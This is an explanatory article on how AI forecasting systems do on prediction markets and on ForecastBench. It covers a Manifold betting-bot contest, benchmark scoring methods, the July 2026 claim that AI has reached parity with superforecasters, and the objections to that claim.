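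CDBiddulph would measure profit on 8 January 2025, including paper profits on unresolved questions. A linked question would resolve to the best bot's profit as a percentage, with each Ṁ1 counting as 1%, up to 100%. At one point it traded at 68%, so traders expected the best bot to make roughly Ṁ68.

Few people took part, although CDBiddulph offered starter code and up to about $50 towards each entrant's model costs. The only bot with reported results was CDBiddulph's own. It ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with search results and a prompt adapted from FiveThirtyNine, another forecasting bot. It placed 913 bets, after excluding 75 duplicate questions produced by the selection script and 12 others that it skipped, mostly because they had closed or were already at 1% or 99%.

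CDBiddulph hid the prices from the model to see whether it could forecast without help from human traders. The bot then bought YES if the model's probability was above the price and NO if it was below, however small the gap.

The bot lost Ṁ24 overall. An early bet on a Californian earthquake made Ṁ34, and for a while the bot seemed comfortably in profit. Without that win, it would have lost Ṁ59. The losses came as questions resolved at the end of the month. Many prices were already close to 0% or 100% on 1 December, and the model's forecasts were less extreme, much like the hedged forecasts of Halawi and colleagues' system.

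One of these questions, about the wrestling company WWE, was trading at 97%. The model's forecast was 88%, so the bot bought NO, and the question resolved YES. The bot lost its whole stake even though the model's Brier score was very good, at (0.88 − 1)² = 0.0144. The market price scored better, at 0.0009. According to CDBiddulph, the model's forecast was based on the question's full five-month period instead of the month that was left.

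### How little a loss of Ṁ24 proves

If all 913 bets were independent and every price was fair and close to 50%, each bet would win or lose Ṁ1 with equal chance. The standard deviation would be Ṁ1 for a single bet and √913, or about Ṁ30, for the total. A bot that picked sides by coin flip would therefore often lose Ṁ24 or more in total.

The result is compatible with a true average return of between about −9% and +4% per bet. A bot with a real 5% advantage would need about 1,600 such bets before its expected profit reached two standard deviations.

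The actual uncertainty was probably larger, because the bot bought many long shots. A fair Ṁ1 bet on a 3% chance has a standard deviation of √(0.97 / 0.03), or about Ṁ5.7, and adds as much variance as 32 even-odds Ṁ1 bets. Before the contest, a commenter worried that some bot would make Ṁ100 by luck, and CDBiddulph calculated that a randomly betting bot had only a 0.07% chance of doing so. That calculation assumed every price was 50%, but a bot that bought long shots at random could reach Ṁ100 much more easily.

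The contest also left out Manifold's fee of Ṁ0.25 per API bet. On 913 bets the fee comes to Ṁ228, more than nine times the loss. With the fee, a Ṁ1 bet costs Ṁ1.25, so a bot buying at 50% needs a true probability of 62.5% to break even. A bot buying above 80% cannot make a profit even if it is certain to win.

### Why profit and accuracy come apart

When a bot bets a fixed stake, its forecast affects its profit only by being above or below the price, which determines whether it buys YES or NO. On the WWE question, a forecast of 5% would have led to the same bet as the model's forecast of 88%, and the same Ṁ1 loss, but the Brier score would have been 0.90. A bot can also make money with poor forecasts. Suppose events with a true probability of 30% trade at 20%, and a bot forecasts 90% for each. Its average Brier score is 0.57, worse than the price's 0.22, but its average return from buying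 YES is 50%.

Profit would track accuracy more closely if the bot could choose its stakes and bet more where there was better reason to think the price was wrong. One commenter on the challenge complained that the flat Ṁ1 bet prevented this. CDBiddulph wanted bots to take a position on every question, so that they could not succeed by exploiting a few patterns in prices. Larger stakes also need enough liquidity, since a big bet in a small pool loses much of its potential profit by moving the price.

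Another commenter pointed out that traders are slow to adjust prices as a deadline approaches, so extreme prices in December are often not extreme enough. If a question trades at 97% and the true probability is 98.5%, the error adds only 0.0002 to the price's average Brier score, but anyone who buys NO at that price loses half their stake on average.

Showing the model the price would not necessarily have helped. If the bot had averaged the two forecasts on the WWE question, giving the price four times the weight of the model, it would have reached 95.2% and still bought NO, because the price was 97%. To avoid that trade, it would also have needed to require a minimum gap between its forecast and the price. Profits are also harder to interpret when a bot sees the price, because it can then make money by correcting regular mistakes in prices or by following the best human traders.

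CDBiddulph concluded that a future contest should use questions priced near 50%, avoid the end of the year and let bots trade over a longer period. A commenter thought contests scored on accuracy suited language models better. Metaculus' *Q4 AI Benchmarking* describes such a contest from the same months, in which 44 bots forecast 402 questions and ten professional forecasters answered 122 of them. The professionals beat the best bot, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

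### Tools for repeating the tests

CDBiddulph published the model's reasoning, search results, forecast and price for every bet, so anyone can calculate Brier scores, which the contest did not use. Two software packages make it easier to run new tests.

*Prediction Market Agent Tooling*, from the blockchain developer Gnosis, can run a bot on a set of Manifold questions and compare its forecasts with the crowd's. The comparison is quick and costs no mana, but on open questions, like FutureSearch's estimate, it measures agreement with the crowd, not accuracy. The package also supports live trading on the site. Its documentation gives no results for language models on Manifold.

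*ManifoldBot* runs the full trading loop with a GPT model. It bets only when the forecast differs from the price by at least 5 percentage points and the model's stated confidence is at least 60%. The 9-point gap on the WWE question would have met the 5-point minimum, so the rule might not have prevented that loss. Its developers have published no trading results with the package either.

Bots were still posting forecasts and placing bets in 2026. One bet a total of Ṁ134 on YES in Manifold's *Will a multi-agent AI system publicly outperform a solo frontier model*. The question had only three traders and about Ṁ189 in bets, so its crowd forecast was largely the bot's own.

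## ForecastBench and unresolved questions, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute launched ForecastBench, a benchmark made up entirely of questions that nobody can yet answer. Every two weeks the institute publishes a new set, collects forecasts by a deadline and waits for the outcomes. Because the outcomes do not exist when a model makes its forecasts, they cannot leak into its training data or search results.

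Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, describe two types of question. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Manifold supplied 405 of the 2,060 market questions in the paper's question bank, compared with 915 from Polymarket, 722 from Metaculus and 18 from the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The bank also held 4,375 dataset questions, for example on whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. A program creates these by filling in templates with public data.

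Karger and colleagues kept only heavily traded market questions and used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove low-quality ones. These filters should exclude most of the personal and joke questions that filled dynomight's sample. For each question set, they then drew equally from every source and spread the questions across topics. Manifold therefore gets about as much weight as Polymarket, although it supplied fewer than half as many questions to the pool.

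The institute creates each set ten days before the forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people. On the day it creates the set, it also records a freeze value for every question, which for a market question is the market price. Some models' prompts include this value and others don't, so the benchmark can measure how much the price helps.

Because some market questions stay open for years, Karger and colleagues gave forecasts on unresolved questions a provisional score, the squared distance from the crowd forecast on the day before scoring. Like FutureSearch's estimate of its own accuracy, this method rewards agreement with the crowd. It also makes forecasts look too accurate. A forecast of 30% scores only 0.01 while the market price is 20%, but its final score will be 0.09 if the event doesn't happen or 0.49 if it does. Unlike FutureSearch, ForecastBench uses a crowd forecast made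 after the model's, so a model gets credit for anticipating a change in the price.

### Humans and models in 2024

In July 2024, 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public forecast a random sample of 200 of the questions given to the models. Each member of the public answered 20 questions in about an hour, which gave an average of 49 forecasts per question. The superforecasters had nine days and, as a group, made about eight forecasts per question. They worked alone for the first half of that time, then could read and discuss one another's forecasts. Karger and colleagues scored each group's median forecast.

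ForecastBench tested 17 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best, using a "scratchpad" prompt from Halawi and colleagues that takes the model through a series of reasoning steps.

| Forecaster | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.074 | 0.118 | 0.096 |
| Public | 0.089 | 0.153 | 0.121 |
| Claude, with freeze values | 0.107 | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Claude, with freeze values and news | 0.112 | 0.142 | 0.127 |
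| Claude, with neither | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.136 |

The overall score is the average of the other two columns, so 76 market questions count for as much as 422 forecasts on dataset questions. The superforecasters did better than both the public and Claude (p < 0.001 for each).

Seeing the market price improved Claude's score on market questions from 0.133 to 0.107, but the price alone scored better still, at 0.097 on the same questions (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025, *AIA Forecaster*).

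Karger and colleagues pooled the four market sources, and nobody seems to have published ForecastBench results for Manifold questions alone. An equal split between nine sources would put only about 22 Manifold questions in the human set. One wrong 90% forecast would then add 0.81 / 22 ≈ 0.037 to the average Brier score, twice the gap between Claude and the public on market questions. The institute publishes every question with its source, along with the forecasts, so anyone could calculate a Manifold score from the many rounds since.

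### GPT-4.5 copies the price

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that by October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in model scores in a straight line and expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

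These scores are not comparable with those in the table because the institute had begun to adjust every score for the difficulty of the questions. It did this because GPT-4.5 had not answered any of the questions that the superforecasters answered in 2024. For market questions, it measures difficulty by the Brier score of the market price. For dataset questions, it estimates difficulty statistically from how forecasters did, linking the superforecasters to newer models through older models that answered some of the same questions as each.

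GPT-4.5 was also the best model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones, largely because it copied the market prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and a median difference from them of half a percentage point, and 26 of 122 matched exactly. Bastani and colleagues pointed out that copying works because markets are accurate, but reveals little about the model's ability.

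The institute now keeps two main leaderboards. The baseline board is for models that aren't given market prices or tools, while the tournament board allows any method. On market questions, the best baseline scores were improving by 0.036 a year, compared with 0.015 on the tournament board. A tournament model that copies the market price starts with a good score and has less room to improve.

### The claim of parity

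In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. Its post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, ranked a system from the company Cassi AI first among them. Cassi's system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and gets forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and gives the final forecast.

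The institute tested whether each system's accuracy differed from that of the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with modest differences in either direction, because a noisy comparison rarely gives a low p-value.

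Cassi's system and an anonymous entry also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers this important because market questions more often need judgement about one-off events.

The post lists several caveats. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the statistical method for comparing them with today's systems gets less reliable over time. The ranking may change as more questions resolve. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

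The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but seems to have published no results by early December. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) still cited the July post in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans.

### How the market score works now

On the tournament board, a forecaster's adjusted score on market questions is their Brier score minus the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. On those questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market price had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173.

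The institute converts this into the Brier Index, on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)).

C is the average Brier score of the market price over all resolved market questions. It was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026. For the superforecasters, the index is 100 × (1 − √0.0596) ≈ 75.6.

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) used this formula to calculate what a forecaster would score by submitting only the market price. The displayed price is ten days old by the deadline, and its Brier score is 0.0076 worse than the newer price's.

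| Forecast | Brier score minus the market's | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed price | +0.0076 | 70.93 |
| Price on the due date | 0 | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |

Three quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no better than the displayed price. The institute also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Their median index was 51.5 without it, barely better than forecasting 50% on every question, and 68.1 with it. Even with the price, a typical model's adjustments made its forecasts less accurate than the price alone.

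Index values from different dates are not comparable. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The market had done worse on newly resolved questions, which raised C from about 0.056 to 0.077.

### Matching superforecasters without provably beating the price

Dominus tested 527 entries, human and AI, against the market price. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. To count as significantly better, an entry needed a p-value of about 0.0001 (0.05 / 527). Cassi's system came closest with 0.004, and the superforecasters had 0.017.

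This does not contradict the institute's finding, because the institute compared AI systems with superforecasters, whereas Dominus compared each of them with the price. The adjusted scores of Cassi's system and the superforecasters differ by 0.005, and their 95% intervals, −0.040 to −0.006 and −0.035 to −0.002, overlap almost completely, so the two could easily be equally accurate. Both intervals also end close to zero, so neither lead over the price remains statistically significant after such a strict correction, though both could still be somewhat better than the market.

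Dominus thinks the uncorrected results are fair for the superforecasters and Cassi's system, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This reason is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human baseline from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute chose because it was already near the top of the leaderboard.

The adjusted score subtracts the price on the due date, which is more accurate than the price forecasters were shown. This also makes the test harder than the one Dominus describes, which uses the displayed price. The institute prefers the newer price because tournament systems can search for it. Against the displayed price, both leads would be about 0.008 larger.

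### Good Judgment's objections

The strongest criticism of the parity claim came from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses. It has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead of AI, but several of its objections are about facts the institute accepts.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from July 2026, objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score has stayed fixed since 2024. It also argues that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. The group stage in 2024 only partly answers this objection. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that even the company's smallest projects usually have at least 16 superforecasters per question, about twice as many as in the study, and let them update as news arrives.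 A better-organised human team might therefore have scored higher, though nobody has measured by how much on these questions.

Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test judgement as much as the institute suggests. Its examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can largely answer these questions from sports and climate data.

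Another objection is that the leading systems may be copying prices, as GPT-4.5 did. Copying alone is unlikely to explain the score of Cassi's system, since copying even the newer price would have given it an index of only 72.26. The system may still have started from the price and made useful adjustments. Some superforecasters did the same in 2024, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

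A system that relies on markets may fail to detect their errors. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market. The system's explanation for one of its forecasts was that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but if the market was at 92%, their Brier score on that one question was only 0.0064 better than the market's.

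Some superforecasters raised a different problem in a survey by the institute. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who noted that, with several AI systems entering every two weeks, some system would eventually beat the human score by chance. The institute's p-values do not correct for this.

Good Judgment also pointed to Metaculus's tournaments, where professionals had often beaten bots by a wide margin. But Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led the top ten bots by only 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 tournament, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935).

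### Does a model add anything to the price?

Forecasts that cannot beat the market may still contain information that the price doesn't reflect. One way to test this is to average the forecasts with the price, which gave Halawi and colleagues a small improvement on the crowd. Alur and colleagues, at the investment firm Bridgewater, repeated the test with a stronger system called the AIA Forecaster.

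Ten AI agents research a question separately, each choosing its next search based on what it has found so far. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements among them and runs further searches to resolve them. Finally, a formula moves the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, because the models tend to give forecasts too close to 50%.

In a backtest on the 76 market questions from 2024, the system scored 0.075, about the same as the superforecasters' 0.074. Both search and the market price contributed to the system's result.

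| Method | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Agents that search | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Price alone | – | 0.096 |

Search helped more when the system could not see the price, since the price already reflects much of the news. This may partly explain why news articles did not help Claude in 2024, though Karger and colleagues also used a much simpler search method.

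A weighted average of the AIA Forecaster's predictions and the market price scored 0.079 on these questions. That was better than the price alone but slightly worse than the AIA Forecaster alone, whose predictions already factored in the price.

Alur and colleagues then tried questions from busier markets, leaving out sports and weather. On these questions the market scored 0.111 and the AIA Forecaster 0.126, but a weighted average of the two scored 0.106. The best weights were about two thirds for the market and one third for the AIA Forecaster. The formula for averages used earlier for Halawi and colleagues' system implies that the two forecasts typically differed by about 21 percentage points.

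This is better evidence that a model can add information to a market price, but it still comes from a backtest. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date, and found that this made little difference to ForecastBench scores. But on the busier markets, they spaced five forecast dates between each question's opening and its actual resolution. Halawi and colleagues had avoided spacing dates this way because the time left until the official deadline can hint at the answer.

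Other studies found smaller gains over the market price. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) backtested a new system on 200 ForecastBench market questions from late 2025. The paper compared it with three other AI systems, including earlier ones from Cassi and xAI, using forecasts they had submitted to the benchmark on some or all of the same questions. All four systems used the market price, but none was significantly better than the price alone. Murphy's came closest, with an index 2.3 points higher than the price's. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), Vaticinus Research studied 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that leading models added almost no information beyond the price, while the superforecasters added at least ten times as much in their single round.

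Alur and colleagues also ran their system on live markets in August 2025, without showing it any prices. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it scored 0.100 and the market prices scored 0.111, a difference that could easily be due to chance.
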